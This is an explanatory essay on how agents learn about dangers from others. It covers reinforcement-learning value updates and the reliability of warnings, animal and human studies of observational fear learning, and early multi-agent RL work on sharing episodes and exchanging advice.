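# How reinforcement learning agents learn about dangers from one another

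## What it means for one agent to learn a danger from another

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring rewards over those that bring penalties. The agent can be an animal, a person or a computer program. In vicarious learning, it learns from outcomes that happen to others. A child whose parent warns it about a hot stove can learn to avoid the stove without first being burned, and a robot that receives another robot's crash log can, in principle, learn to avoid a similar crash.

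Learning about dangers from another agent is appealing because trial and error requires each agent to make the mistakes itself. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action, or a similar one, and suffering for it. Every such learner therefore has to encounter every hazard at least once, and sometimes more than once. In the paper's experiments, a program played the video game Pong with a large penalty for steering its paddle into a forbidden zone. It never stopped entering the zone, because it kept forgetting how bad the penalty was and had to relearn it.

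An agent cannot safely learn about some dangers by trial and error, because a single mistake is irreversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. With only its own trials to go on, it can only guess which is which. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that most learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that no single mistake does too much harm. Plaut and his co-authors instead give the agent a source of knowledge beyond its own experience, a mentor who shows what they would do whenever the agent asks. They proved that if lessons carry over between similar situations, the agent can come to perform nearly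 as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

### Policies, values and prediction errors

At each moment an agent finds itself in some situation, or state, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that does the picking. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, defines a policy as a probability for every available action in every state. The value of an option is the reward the agent expects from it, including rewards that come later, which usually count for somewhat less. Learning means correcting these values, and the simplest correction is

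Q_new = Q_old + α(R − Q_old)

Here Q is the value, R is the reward the agent received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the outcome minus the expectation. *Developmental Changes in Learning* (Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger, 2017) explains the rule with an example of people choosing ice cream. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) applies it to fear, where an electric shock counts as an outcome of −1 and a cue with a negative value is one the agent has learned to dread.

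Suppose an agent expects 0.6 from a path, takes it and gets hurt, so that R = −1. The prediction error is −1.6. With α = 0.5, the new value is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so one injury is enough to make the path unattractive. With α = 0.1, the value falls only to 0.44, and it takes five injuries to push it below zero.

A negative value also does not guarantee that the agent stays away. In most of these models, the agent chooses at random, with better odds for the option with the higher value. Under the usual softmax formula with a sensitivity of 3, an agent deciding between the path and staying put, which has a value of 0, takes the path 86% of the time before the injury and 35% of the time after it.

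### Five channels from one agent to another

An observer can feed a demonstrator's experience into much the same arithmetic. What it can feed in depends on what reaches it.

Seeing the other's outcome comes closest to first-hand experience. The observer substitutes the reward it saw the demonstrator get for R, and uses a separate learning rate for outcomes it has only watched. With a rate of 0.3, watching another agent get hurt on the path lowers the path's value from 0.6 to 0.12, whereas the same injury to the observer itself (at α = 0.5) would lower it to −0.2. The observer learns nothing about the options the demonstrator passed over. It also has to assume that it would have fared the same, which is doubtful if the demonstrator was smaller, slower or less well armoured.

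Often an observer sees another agent's emotional reaction but not the harm itself. Kasran, Hughes and De Houwer (2022), in *Learning via instructions about observations*, describe how a demonstrator's fearful behaviour or pained expression can take the place of the shock used in ordinary fear conditioning. The observer can learn from the reaction that something is bad, and roughly how bad, but not what caused the reaction or whether any harm took place. A person terrified of a harmless spider makes the same face as someone who has just met a dangerous one. *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified machine version. The agent receives a sequence of the demonstrator's observations and a single number, whose sign marks the episode as good or bad and whose size marks how strongly.

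An observer gets the least information when it sees only the other agent's action, such as which way it turned, and not what happened next. Bolenz and colleagues model this as surprise at the choice, which increases the observer's own probability of making it. If the observer would have turned left 20% of the time and sees another agent turn left, the surprise is 0.8, and with an imitation rate of 0.5 its own probability of turning left rises to 60%. The surprise doesn't distinguish danger from reward, so the observer copies a detour whether the other agent was avoiding a pit on the direct route or heading for better food. According to *Effects of described demonstrator ability on brain and behavior*, copying works well when the demonstrator makes better choices than the observer would.

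A verbal warning can arrive before anyone present has acted. In the model that Bolenz and colleagues describe, an instruction sets the starting value, which might be −0.8 instead of 0. An instruction can also bias later learning, as people who have heard a recommendation tend to over-count the gains that agree with it and under-count the losses that do not. A bare warning omits the evidence, so the listener cannot tell whether the speaker was harmed, heard about the danger from someone else, or made it up. Artificial agents can warn each other too. In *Co2PO* (2026), a training method for teams of agents, an agent sends a message only when its hazard predictor predicts danger. Without direct training of that predictor, the teams kept to their safety limits less well, presumably because the messages no longer matched the real dangers.

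In reinforcement learning, a record is usually a list of entries, each giving the state, action, reward and next state. Agents can gain a good deal by pooling these entries at the end of every episode. In *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025), the guaranteed limit on each agent's losses shrinks with the square root of the number of agents. But a record holds only what was measured, and the worst events can be the ones measured least. Sanchez and colleagues study what they call non-descriptive terminal conditions, in which the agent dies and the run stops without any penalty. The log of such a death shows a reward of zero and then nothing. If the agent had been collecting rewards until then, a reader of the log could work out the loss from the rewards that stopped coming. If rewards were already rare, a fatal run and an uneventful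 one have the same total reward.

### Counting the harm

Suppose 100 agents face the same hazard, and make the generous assumption that one bad experience teaches an agent to avoid it for good. If the agents share nothing, all 100 get hurt. If they act one after another and each outcome reaches everyone immediately, only the first gets hurt, and the other 99 learn from it.

The same contrast appears in bandit problems, where agents choose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. Shao, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, note that without sharing, the group's total regret grows at least in proportion to the number of agents. With full sharing, some algorithms keep the total below a limit that does not depend on the number of agents. Their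 model assumes that every report is truthful and that agents act in turn, each seeing the earlier reports before it moves. It also counts small, recoverable losses, so it is better evidence for how sharing reduces total losses than for any claim about deaths.

Agents benefit from each other's reports only if they act in turn. If 100 agents step into a hazard at the same moment, all 100 get hurt before any report can help. If ten new agents reach it each day and reports spread only at the end of the third day, 30 get hurt. *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes a formal version of this problem, in which agents that choose in parallel, without an update in between, repeat each other's poor choices. The effect is worst in the first rounds, when the agents know little. Clinical trials, an example used in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), involve the same trade-off.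 Treating patients in groups saves time, but no patient benefits from the results of others in the same group.

Distance between agents causes similar harm. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) considers a network in which the best option changes and only one agent finds out. In the paper's worst case, at least half the agents are far from the one that knows, and each loses reward in proportion to the time the news takes to travel.

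Someone still has to take the risk first. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, give the example of Adélie penguins, which wait at the water's edge until one dives in. If no predator appears, the rest follow. Economic models of this situation predict that everyone holds back, hoping another will take the risk, so the group explores too little. In some of the experiments on people that they review, participants explored less in groups than alone, but in another, exposure to adventurous partners made them explore more.

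### What a warning is worth

Every report discussed so far has been true, but real warnings are sometimes wrong. Whether an agent should heed a warning depends on how often its source is wrong and whether it tends to overstate or understate danger.

Suppose a path has a 2% chance of hiding a hazard. Walking into the hazard lowers an agent's reward by 100, and avoiding the path when it is safe lowers it by 5. If p is the chance of danger, avoiding the path is better when 100p is greater than 5(1 − p), or when p exceeds 5/105, about 4.8%. At 2%, the agent does better to take the path. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses a slightly different rule, which counts the loss from avoiding whether or not the danger is real, so the threshold becomes 5/100, or 5%. In Nesse's example, fleeing a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile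 whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%, even though up to 99% of such flights will be false alarms.

When the chance of danger is 2%, the agent should take the path. Suppose it then gets a warning from a peer that warns in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such paths, the peer warns about 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of its 116 warnings are correct, so the chance of danger after a warning is about 15.5%. That is well over the threshold, so the agent should stay away, even though about five in six warnings are false.

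A second peer warns on 60% of dangerous paths and 40% of safe ones. Over 1,000 paths, it gives 12 true warnings and 392 false ones. A warning from this peer raises the chance of danger only to about 3%, so the agent should keep walking.

| Policy over 1,000 paths | Times hurt | Needless detours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all warnings | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Obey the 90%/10% peer | 2 | 98 | 690 |
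| Obey the 60%/40% peer | 8 | 392 | 2,760 |

Obeying the weaker peer prevents 12 injuries but still leaves the agent worse off than if it had ignored every warning. With these penalties, a peer is worth obeying only if it warns at least 2.45 times as often in dangerous cases as in safe ones. The better peer's ratio is 9, and the weaker peer's is 1.5.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a peer's warnings are. A peer that never warned about anything would be useless, yet it would be wrong on only 20 paths in 1,000, while the better peer would be wrong on 100. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, found a similar result in a mathematical model of animals that listen to other species' alarms. The most useful callers were those with similar vulnerability to the listener's, and they made more errors overall because they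 favoured the kind of error that was less harmful to both. Similar vulnerability matters because a caller may warn accurately about dangers that don't threaten the listener. Hornbills respond to monkey alarms about eagles, which hunt both, but ignore monkey alarms about leopards, which rarely threaten the birds.

Many learning systems reduce all this to a trust weight, a number that sets how strongly a peer's information changes the agent's values or choices. At a weight of 0 the agent ignores the peer, and at 1 it fully accepts the peer's report. A fixed weight works well for a peer whose errors are unintentional and consistent, but badly for a competitor because, as Chelărescu warns, an agent that can shape what others learn may use that power to deceive them.

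### Obeyed warnings go untested

In the example, the rates of 90% and 10% were known. An agent would normally have to learn them by comparing warnings with what happened, but when it obeys a warning, it does not find out whether the warning was true.

An agent that obeys the better peer turns back on 116 paths and walks 884, getting hurt on 2 of them. It would get about the same results if only about one path in 440 were dangerous and the peer issued its 116 warnings at random. The obedient agent therefore cannot tell whether its peer's warnings are informative or random unless it knows from some other source how common the hazard is.

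Agents can fall into the same trap with fears they learn first-hand. *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction* describes the absence of pain after avoidance as a "deceptive safety" that keeps the fear going. To escape the trap, the agent has to walk down a path it has good reason to fear. In the worked example, each such test scores about 11 lower, on average, than turning back. If the hazard allows no second try, the agent can check the warning safely only by watching another agent ignore it.

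## Animals and people that learn fear by watching and by being told, 1960s to 2018

In the 1960s, the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that reinforcement can be vicarious, meaning that a person who sees someone else rewarded or punished for an action becomes more or less likely to do it. In a 1965 experiment, he showed young children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult get punished copied the attack less often than children who saw the adult get rewarded. When Bandura then offered every child treats for repeating what the adult had done, the difference disappeared. The children who saw the punishment had therefore learned the attack as well, but had held back from copying it.

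Bandura divided learning from others into four steps. The observer has to pay attention to what the demonstrator does, remember it, be able to reproduce it, and have some reinforcement, or motivation, for acting on it. A child who looks away while a sibling touches a hot stove fails at attention, and one who forgets it by the next day fails at retention. Reproduction is rarely a problem with dangers, because staying away from a stove takes no skill. Motivation is harder to explain, because the child has never been burned and something else has to make the stove frightening. *Watch and Learn*, a review by Skversky-Blocq, Haaker and Shechner (2021), places research on vicarious fear within Bandura's social learning theory, but much of that research is about where the fear comes from.

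### Monkeys that feared snakes but not flowers

Most wild-reared rhesus monkeys fear snakes, but most laboratory-reared ones do not. PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes* summarises a 1980 comparison of 10 monkeys of each kind, which measured fear partly by whether a monkey would approach food on the far side of a snake. In the mid-1980s, Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues let laboratory-reared monkeys watch a wild-reared one panic at a snake. Within several sessions most of the observers had become intensely afraid of snakes, and they remained so three months later. Observers became more frightened if the monkey they watched was more frightened.

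Those experiments left open whether a monkey could learn to fear any object in this way. This is hard to test because monkeys don't normally panic at harmless things such as flowers. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, got round this by editing videotapes of two monkeys panicking at snakes. They replaced the snake with either a smaller toy snake or silk flowers, so the panic was identical on both sets of tapes.

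The experimenters showed 22 laboratory-reared monkeys films of a monkey panicking at either snakes or flowers. Each monkey saw 144 one-minute scenes of panic over 12 sessions. To test the monkeys, the experimenters put toy snakes or flowers in an open box with a treat on the far side, timed how long each monkey took to reach over the box, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing and clutching the cage. Before the films, both groups reached quickly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had seen panic at snakes hesitated and showed distress, while those that had seen panic at flowers reached as quickly as before.

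Cook and Mineka's second experiment, with 20 monkeys, tested whether watching any panic makes a monkey nervous of reptiles. Every monkey saw both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group saw panic at the crocodile and calm at the rabbit, and learned to fear the crocodile. The other group saw the reverse and feared neither, so seeing panic was not enough on its own to make monkeys fear the crocodile. Difficulty noticing the flowers did not explain the results of the first experiment, because when pictures of flowers signalled food, monkeys learned about them roughly as fast as they learned about toy snakes.

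In an earlier version of the flower experiment, 13 monkeys watched a demonstrator panic at flowers and stay calm near snakes, and two of them mistakenly became afraid of snakes. Cook and Mineka suggest that the scenes followed each other so closely that these monkeys linked some of the fear to the wrong object.

One of the two monkeys on the tapes had herself learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey. Every observer watched both monkeys, so the experiment can't show whether her tapes worked as well as those of the wild-born monkey.

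People also learn some fears more easily than others. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) reviews experiments in which people saw pictures and received electric shocks. After a single shock paired with a picture of a snake or spider, people kept reacting to the picture through ten further showings without shocks. Five shocks paired with pictures of things such as houses did not have this effect. The type of object affected whether the monkeys acquired the fear at all, but in people it mostly affected how slowly the fear faded. In the update rule for values, it is as if the learning rate depended on the cue and on whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

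People have heard bad things about snakes all their lives, so culture might explain the results of experiments on people. To separate culture from evolution, some experimenters used modern dangers. In one experiment, fear of snakes and spiders outlasted fear of electrical outlets, but in another, guns pointed at the viewer and paired with loud noise conditioned fear about as well as snakes paired with shocks. Ohman and Mineka think people were already reacting strongly to the guns before any learning. The monkeys are better evidence for an evolved bias, because they had never encountered snakes, crocodiles, flowers or rabbits before the experiments. The bias protects a monkey from false alarms about flowers, but presumably it would also make the monkey slower to learn from a true alarm about them.

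### Birds that learned from other birds

Blackbirds can learn from one another to treat a harmless bird as a predator. Many birds mob predators, gathering round to harass them. According to *Cultural transmission of enemy recognition* (1978), captive blackbirds that saw another blackbird mobbing while an unfamiliar, harmless bird was in view began to mob the harmless bird too, and continued when they later met it alone. The habit could pass along a chain of at least six birds, none of which had its own reason to think the bird was dangerous. Curio, Ernst and Vieth (1978), in *The Adaptive Significance of Avian Mobbing*, report that the learned response was about as strong as the response to a real predator.

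The blackbirds were somewhat selective, since they learned less well to mob an artificial object than a bird. Wild reed warblers were more selective. Cuckoos lay their eggs in reed warblers' nests. Davies and Welbergen found in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism* that warblers mobbed cuckoos more after watching their neighbours do so. Watching neighbours mob a harmless parrot did not change how they treated parrots or cuckoos.

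Great tits can learn to avoid bitter prey by watching another bird taste it once. Thorogood, Kokko and Mappes (2018), in *Social transmission of avoidance among predators facilitates the spread of novel prey*, made artificial prey from paper packets containing bits of almond. Half the packets were camouflaged and tasted normal. The other half had a symbol that made them almost three times as visible, and contained almond soaked in a bitter, mildly toxic chemical. Before foraging, half the birds watched a video of another great tit tasting one of the bitter packets, shaking its head and wiping its beak on a perch.

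On the first day, the video reduced the conspicuous prey's risk of being eaten by 32.1%. Of the birds that had seen it, 67% chose a camouflaged packet first, compared with 53% of the others. The experimenters repeated the foraging test on two more days without showing the video. Both groups improved at a similar rate, and the birds that had seen the video stayed ahead despite having eaten fewer bitter packets themselves.

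Thorogood and colleagues think the birds that watched the video linked the disgust to the symbol, although the experiment did not identify exactly which cue they used. The researchers argue that if the video had only made these birds nervous of anything conspicuous, its effect should have worn off by the second day, because they had had less first-hand experience of the bitter taste.

They then used a mathematical model to estimate how this kind of learning affects the prey. Bright warning colours are an evolutionary puzzle, because the first brightly coloured prey are easy to find and no predator knows yet that they taste bad. As a simplified example, suppose there are 100 predators and 80 bright prey, and each predator has to eat one to learn to avoid them. All 80 die before every predator has learned. If each bad meal also teaches one predator that is watching, 50 meals teach all 100 predators,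 and 30 prey survive.

The model follows the shares of bright and camouflaged prey over time. Bright prey take over only if they start above a certain share of the population, and this threshold is lower when predators learn from each other. In one example, bright prey that start at 20% of the population take over if predators learn from each other and die out if they don't. Once bright prey have taken over in one place, migrants from there can help bright prey in nearby places cross the threshold.

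Later experiments extended the results to other birds and to the wild. In captivity, blue tits also learned from watching another bird eat bad-tasting food, and Thorogood, Mappes and Hämäläinen found a stronger effect in them than in great tits (*Social learning within and across predator species reduces attacks*). Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues studied both species in a field experiment (*Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure*). They could not observe everything each bird saw, so they estimated it from which birds spent time together. According to *Social transmission in the wild predator population reduces predation*, birds that had probably seen others eat bitter almonds of one colour were less likely to choose that colour.

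### The standard experiment on people

Experiments on people use films and mild electric shocks, because experimenters can't terrify people the way snakes terrify monkeys. *Endogenous opioids regulate social threat learning in humans* describes a typical experiment with 43 participants. Each participant wears electrodes that could deliver a shock and watches a film of a demonstrator looking at blue and yellow squares. One colour appears 24 times, and on 12 of those the demonstrator gets a shock to the wrist, twists the arm and winces. The other colour never comes with a shock.

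The participant then sees the same squares without the demonstrator. The experimenters measure skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. A larger response to the dangerous colour than to the safe one counts as learned fear. Participants never receive a shock from either square, so any difference must come from watching the film. In this study, the experimenters tested participants again 72 hours later to see whether the fear had lasted.

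This way of measuring fear has two weaknesses. Ohman and Mineka point out that skin conductance also rises with attention, interest and general excitement, so a response is not proof of fear. The fear may also fade during the test, because each time a square appears without a shock, the participant gets evidence that it is safe.

Most demonstrators in these experiments have been actors or people on film. *Physiological synchrony predicts observational threat learning in humans* describes a more natural version, in which two ordinary participants took turns being shocked and watching. Observers whose bodily arousal followed the demonstrator's more closely later reacted more strongly to the dangerous picture. The procedure also works with children. In *Vicarious conditioned fear acquisition and extinction in child–parent dyads*, 83 children aged 8 to 12 watched films of a parent and of a stranger,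 and reacted more to the colours paired with shocks to either adult than to the safe colour. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues describe one study in which children's skin responses differed between the two cues, but the children could not say which one they feared more.

### Direct, observed and instructed fear

In 2004, the psychologists Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared fear that people had learned from shocks, from watching someone else get shocked, and from being told. They tested each kind with pictures that people could see clearly and with masked pictures. A masked picture is replaced by another so quickly that the viewer is not aware of having seen it. According to *Social modulation of decision-making*, people who had learned from shocks or from watching reacted to both kinds of picture, while people who had only been told reacted only to the pictures they could see clearly.

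Instructed fear therefore seems to depend on recognising the cue and recalling what someone said about it. If so, a verbal warning may be less useful when a danger appears too suddenly to be identified. Because the masking took place in the test and not during learning, the result does not show that people learn by watching without understanding what they see. In an experiment with pairs of friends, reviewed by Skversky-Blocq and colleagues, observers who had worked out which cue came with the shock later showed a clearer difference in their responses to the two cues than observers who had not.

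Words and observation can also work together. To produce lasting fear in young children, the same review recommends first telling them something bad about an unfamiliar object and then showing them a frightened face next to it.

All three kinds of learning involve the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps to store and express fear. *Learning to fear novel stimuli by observing others* (Lanzilotto, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2025) explains what happens there when an animal learns from a shock. At first, certain cells in the amygdala respond to the shock but not to the light or sound that comes before it. As the light or sound is paired with the shock, the connections that carry its signal to these cells grow stronger, until it can activate them on its own. The amygdala then triggers bodily reactions through other parts of the brain.

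Olsson told Live Science, in *Brain Can Learn Fear By Seeing Others’ Fears*, that the amygdala was active both when people watched someone else get shocked and when they expected shocks themselves. Rat pups don't acquire their mothers' fears when drugs shut down part of the pups' amygdala. In a 2001 brain-scanning study, Phelps and her colleagues found that the amygdala, mainly on the left side, also responded to a coloured square when people had only been told that it might bring a shock.

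Learning fear from experience and learning it by watching differ most clearly in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Lanzilotto and colleagues report that rodents with this region switched off learn poorly from watching others but normally from their own shocks. Learning by watching also uses brain areas that process faces and other people's behaviour. People who are only told about a danger feel no pain and see no frightened face, so they have to learn what the cue means through language and memory.

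### Does another's distress take the place of pain?

In ordinary fear conditioning, a neutral cue such as a light is paired with an unconditioned stimulus, which is something unpleasant without any learning, such as a shock. One explanation of observational threat learning is that the demonstrator's distress acts as the unconditioned stimulus. On this account, an animal finds a terrified face unpleasant without any learning, and comes to fear whatever the demonstrator is reacting to by association. *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children* explains children's learned fears this way. The alternative is that the observer needs a separate social process, such as empathy or an understanding of what the other is going through.

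Mineka and Cook tested the conditioning explanation on monkeys in three experiments published in 1993. In the first, observers showed more fear while watching when the demonstrator showed more fear, as expected if the demonstrator's fear is itself unpleasant to see. In the second, all the observers were distressed in the first session, but only those that could see the snake stayed distressed in later ones. They conclude that the sight of another monkey's fear soon loses its effect. In the third, one session was enough to make monkeys fear the snake itself, which may explain why the observers that could see it stayed distressed.

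This explanation fits experiments on rats less well. In *Social Transmission of Avoidance Behavior under Situational Change* (Masuda and Aou, 2009), rats watched a partner enter a dark compartment, get shocked and come back. Afterwards, rats that had once been shocked there themselves took longer to go in, but rats that had never been shocked did not, and if anything went in sooner. If distress were a full substitute for pain, the inexperienced rats should have learned some avoidance too.

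But the experiment included only 12 inexperienced rats, and they saw a single episode of shock. The 16 experienced rats had already begun to enter the compartment again, so their partners' distress may have revived an old fear rather than taught a new one. A rat may need to have felt a shock itself before another rat's reaction means much to it.

Evidence on empathy is also mixed. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues describe a study in which people learned stronger fears after being asked to empathise with the demonstrator, and a later replication attempt that found no such effect. They suggest that an observer may need to know only how strongly the demonstrator reacted, without sharing the feeling. In *The causal role of affect sharing in driving vicarious fear learning*, Müllner-Huber, Anton-Boicuk and colleagues (2022) used hypnosis instead. Each of their 39 participants did the standard experiment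 twice, once after a suggestion to share the demonstrator's feelings strongly and once after one to share them weakly.

According to the University of Vienna's *New paper on vicarious fear learning published in PLOS ONE*, when participants strongly shared the demonstrator's distress, they found it more unpleasant and later had stronger skin responses to the dangerous colour. They remembered the number of shocks equally well however strongly they shared the distress, so sharing it strengthened their fear without adding to what they knew. This fits the conditioning explanation, in which a more unpleasant event produces more learning, but it also means that empathy can affect how unpleasant the event is.

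Lanzilotto and colleagues propose that direct and observed fear learning use mostly the same mechanisms and differ mainly in their trigger, which is pain in direct learning and a social signal in observed learning. They suggest that a rough image of a frightened face or body can reach the amygdala by a fast route that bypasses the visual cortex, running from the eye through the superior colliculus in the midbrain and the pulvinar in the thalamus. In recordings from inside the human brain, the amygdala responds to fearful faces after about 70 milliseconds, while the visual cortex takes about 170 milliseconds to respond similarly. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex still copy facial expressions that they are not aware of seeing.

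They also borrow the idea of social affordance, which holds that seeing someone else move prepares the observer to respond in several ways, some of them different from the movement observed. An animal that sees another flee might run too, or it might freeze. Its response could depend on how close the danger is and, perhaps, on who the demonstrator is.

The findings on the anterior cingulate cortex are a problem for any account in which the fast route is enough. Lanzilotto and colleagues acknowledge that the deeper structures may not be able to support observational learning alone. Some cells in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex respond both when the rat is shocked and when it sees another rat shocked, but not to a tone it has learned to fear. The region may therefore help to turn another animal's pain into something like the observer's own, and the observer could then learn by ordinary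 conditioning. In terms of the update rule, the observer would have to infer the outcome from a face or a cry before it could correct the value in the usual way.

Much of the evidence for the fast route comes from experiments on how people and monkeys perceive faces, not on how they learn from them. A more direct test would be to switch off the pulvinar in an animal while it watches another being shocked, and see whether it still learns to fear the cue.

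## Early simulations of reinforcement learners that learn from each other, 1993 to 2016

An animal has to work out what happened to another animal from its face or cry, but a programmer can copy one program's outcomes straight into another's memory. Early simulations of reinforcement learners that shared information were therefore mostly about what to copy, how often and from whom. They measured how quickly a group learned a task in which no mistake was fatal.

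### Hunters on a grid

In 1991, Steven Whitehead described a method called Learning by Watching, in which an agent learned from the situations, actions and rewards of other agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) compared several kinds of sharing between agents and how much communication each one takes.

Tan's agents were simulated hunters chasing prey that moved at random on a 10-by-10 grid. At every step a hunter moved one square up, down, left or right. It received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for each move that caught nothing. It could see only a few squares in each direction, and it sensed only the position of the nearest visible prey relative to itself, or that no prey was in sight.

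The hunters used Q-learning, a method that keeps a separate value for every action in every situation. After each move, a hunter corrected the value of that move with the rule

Q_new = Q_old + α(r + γV − Q_old)

Here r is the immediate reward, V is the value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The γV term lets a hunter learn that stepping towards distant prey is worthwhile, even though only the last step earns the reward.

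In the simplest kind of sharing, a scout that could not catch prey wandered and reported what it saw to a hunter, which used the reports only when it saw no prey itself. A scout helped the hunter catch prey faster, and scouts that could see further helped more. But when two short-sighted hunters scouted for each other, they took longer to catch prey during training than hunters that shared nothing. According to Tan, a short-sighted partner could not stay with the prey long enough for the other hunter to learn to catch up.

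Hunters could also share what they had learned. Some pairs used and updated a single policy, while others kept separate policies and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In another version, a hunter that caught a prey sent its partner a record of the whole chase, or episode, which the partner replayed as if it had made the moves itself. All these pairs learned faster than pairs that shared nothing, but their final performance was the same, and Tan found that no method of sharing was clearly best. Novices learned fastest from the episodes of an expert, a hunter programmed to take the shortest path to the prey.

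| What a hunter sends | Most it sends per step, on average | Effect compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| What it senses and does now | One sensation and action | Better with long sight, worse training with short sight |
| Reports to a common policy | One sensation, action and reward | Faster learning, same final level |
| Its own policy, for averaging | (N − 1) × P × F | Faster learning, same final level |
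| Episodes | (N − 1) × E | Faster learning, same final level |

In the table, N is the number of hunters, P is the size of a policy, F is how often they exchange policies, and E is the size of one entry in an episode. Suppose there are two hunters and each sees four squares in every direction. The nearest prey can be in any of 81 positions or out of sight, which makes 82 situations. With four possible moves in each, a policy holds 328 values. Exchanging policies every 10 steps requires sending about 33 values per step, and exchanging them every 200 steps requires fewer than two. Exchanging episodes requires sending one entry per step, however large the policy is.

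Tan also tried a harder task, in which it took two hunters to catch a prey. With the same range of sight, a hunter that sensed both its partner and the prey would have up to 82 × 82 = 6,724 situations to learn about. These hunters started more slowly than hunters that ignored each other but eventually did much better.

Tan's hunters sent an episode only after a capture, so their partners received only successful episodes. That did no harm on a grid where the worst outcome was a slow hunt. If the grid had contained deadly pits, a hunter that fell into one would never have sent that episode.

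### Asking the best performer

In *On Learning by Exchanging Advice* (2002), Nunes and Oliveira had agents decide when to ask for help and whom to ask, whereas Tan's hunters received whatever their partners sent. Each agent controlled the traffic lights at one crossing, and the crossings were not connected. Four agents learned, each by a different method, and a fifth followed a fixed rule for comparison.

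Because the agents worked differently internally, they could not average their policies, but they could still tell each other what they would do in another agent's situation, which is called action advice. At the start of each round of 50 light cycles, every agent announced its best average score from any round so far. Before each cycle, an agent compared its current average with the highest score announced by a peer. If its average was below about 80% of that score, it asked that peer for advice by sending a description of its traffic. For instance, if the highest announced score was 0.9, an agent averaging 0.7 would ask for advice and one averaging 0.75 would not.

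The adviser went back to the settings it had used in its best round and replied with the share of green time it would give the north and south lanes. The agent that had asked for advice then treated that share as the right answer and adjusted its policy towards it.

In 30 preliminary trials, agents usually came close to the best agent's performance within a few rounds and improved only a little after that. In one trial, an agent found a much better strategy, and its advice raised the scores of two other agents by more than 10%.

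Some of the advice was harmful. A few agents scored well because they had been lucky enough never to meet very heavy traffic, so they hadn't learned how to deal with it. Their scores made them look like experts, but they gave bad advice when struggling agents asked them about traffic jams. The Q-learning agent sometimes gave advice about situations it had never been in, even late in a trial. Nunes and Oliveira warn that bad advice can set back learning, "sometimes beyond recovery".

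The same thing could happen with hazards. An agent that has never encountered a hazard has lost nothing to it, so it may have the best score in the group while knowing the least about how to handle that hazard.

Nunes and Oliveira suggested that agents should learn whom to trust, preferably for each kind of situation separately. Nunes and Oliveira (2003), in *Exchanging Advice and Learning to Trust*, describe advice exchange as developing into a system that improves how agents learn. Oliveira and Nunes (2005), in *Learning by Exchanging Advice*, give the details. By then it was clear to them that the best performer was not always the best adviser, most often because the same action had different results in the two agents' surroundings. An agent that needed advice for a whole round now chose the peer with the highest value of

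trust × average reward of the peer's advice × role discount

The role discount was 1 for a peer with the same team role as the agent and 0.7 for any other peer. Suppose two peers share the agent's role. The first has a trust weight of 0.6 and its advice earns 0.9 on average, while the second has a trust weight of 0.9 and its advice earns 0.7 on average. The products are 0.54 and 0.63, so the agent asks the second peer, which it trusts more.

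After every round, the agent updated its trust in an adviser by comparing the reward the adviser had announced with the reward the agent got by following the advice. The printed formula divides the announced reward by the actual one, which is presumably upside down. An adviser that promised 0.8 when the agent got 0.4 would score 2, and one that promised exactly what the agent got would score only 1, so agents would place the most trust in the advisers that exaggerated most. *Learning From Multiple Sources in Heterogeneous Groups of Agents* (Nunes, 2005) defines trust as proportional to the estimated efficiency of an adviser's advice, which fits dividing the actual reward by the announced one. In the experiments with hunters and prey, Oliveira and Nunes used a simpler rule, which raised trust slightly after a better-than-usual round and lowered it slightly after any other.

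Either rule works better for advice about what to do than for warnings, because obeyed warnings go untested.

The weaker learners gained the most from advice. On a 10-by-10 grid, the best team of hunters trained by an evolutionary method scored 29% higher when it could consult Q-learners and other evolutionary hunters, while the best team of Q-learners scored about the same as before. On a 20-by-20 grid, where the Q-learners were the weaker group, their best team scored 15% higher with advice and the best evolutionary team scored 1.7% lower.

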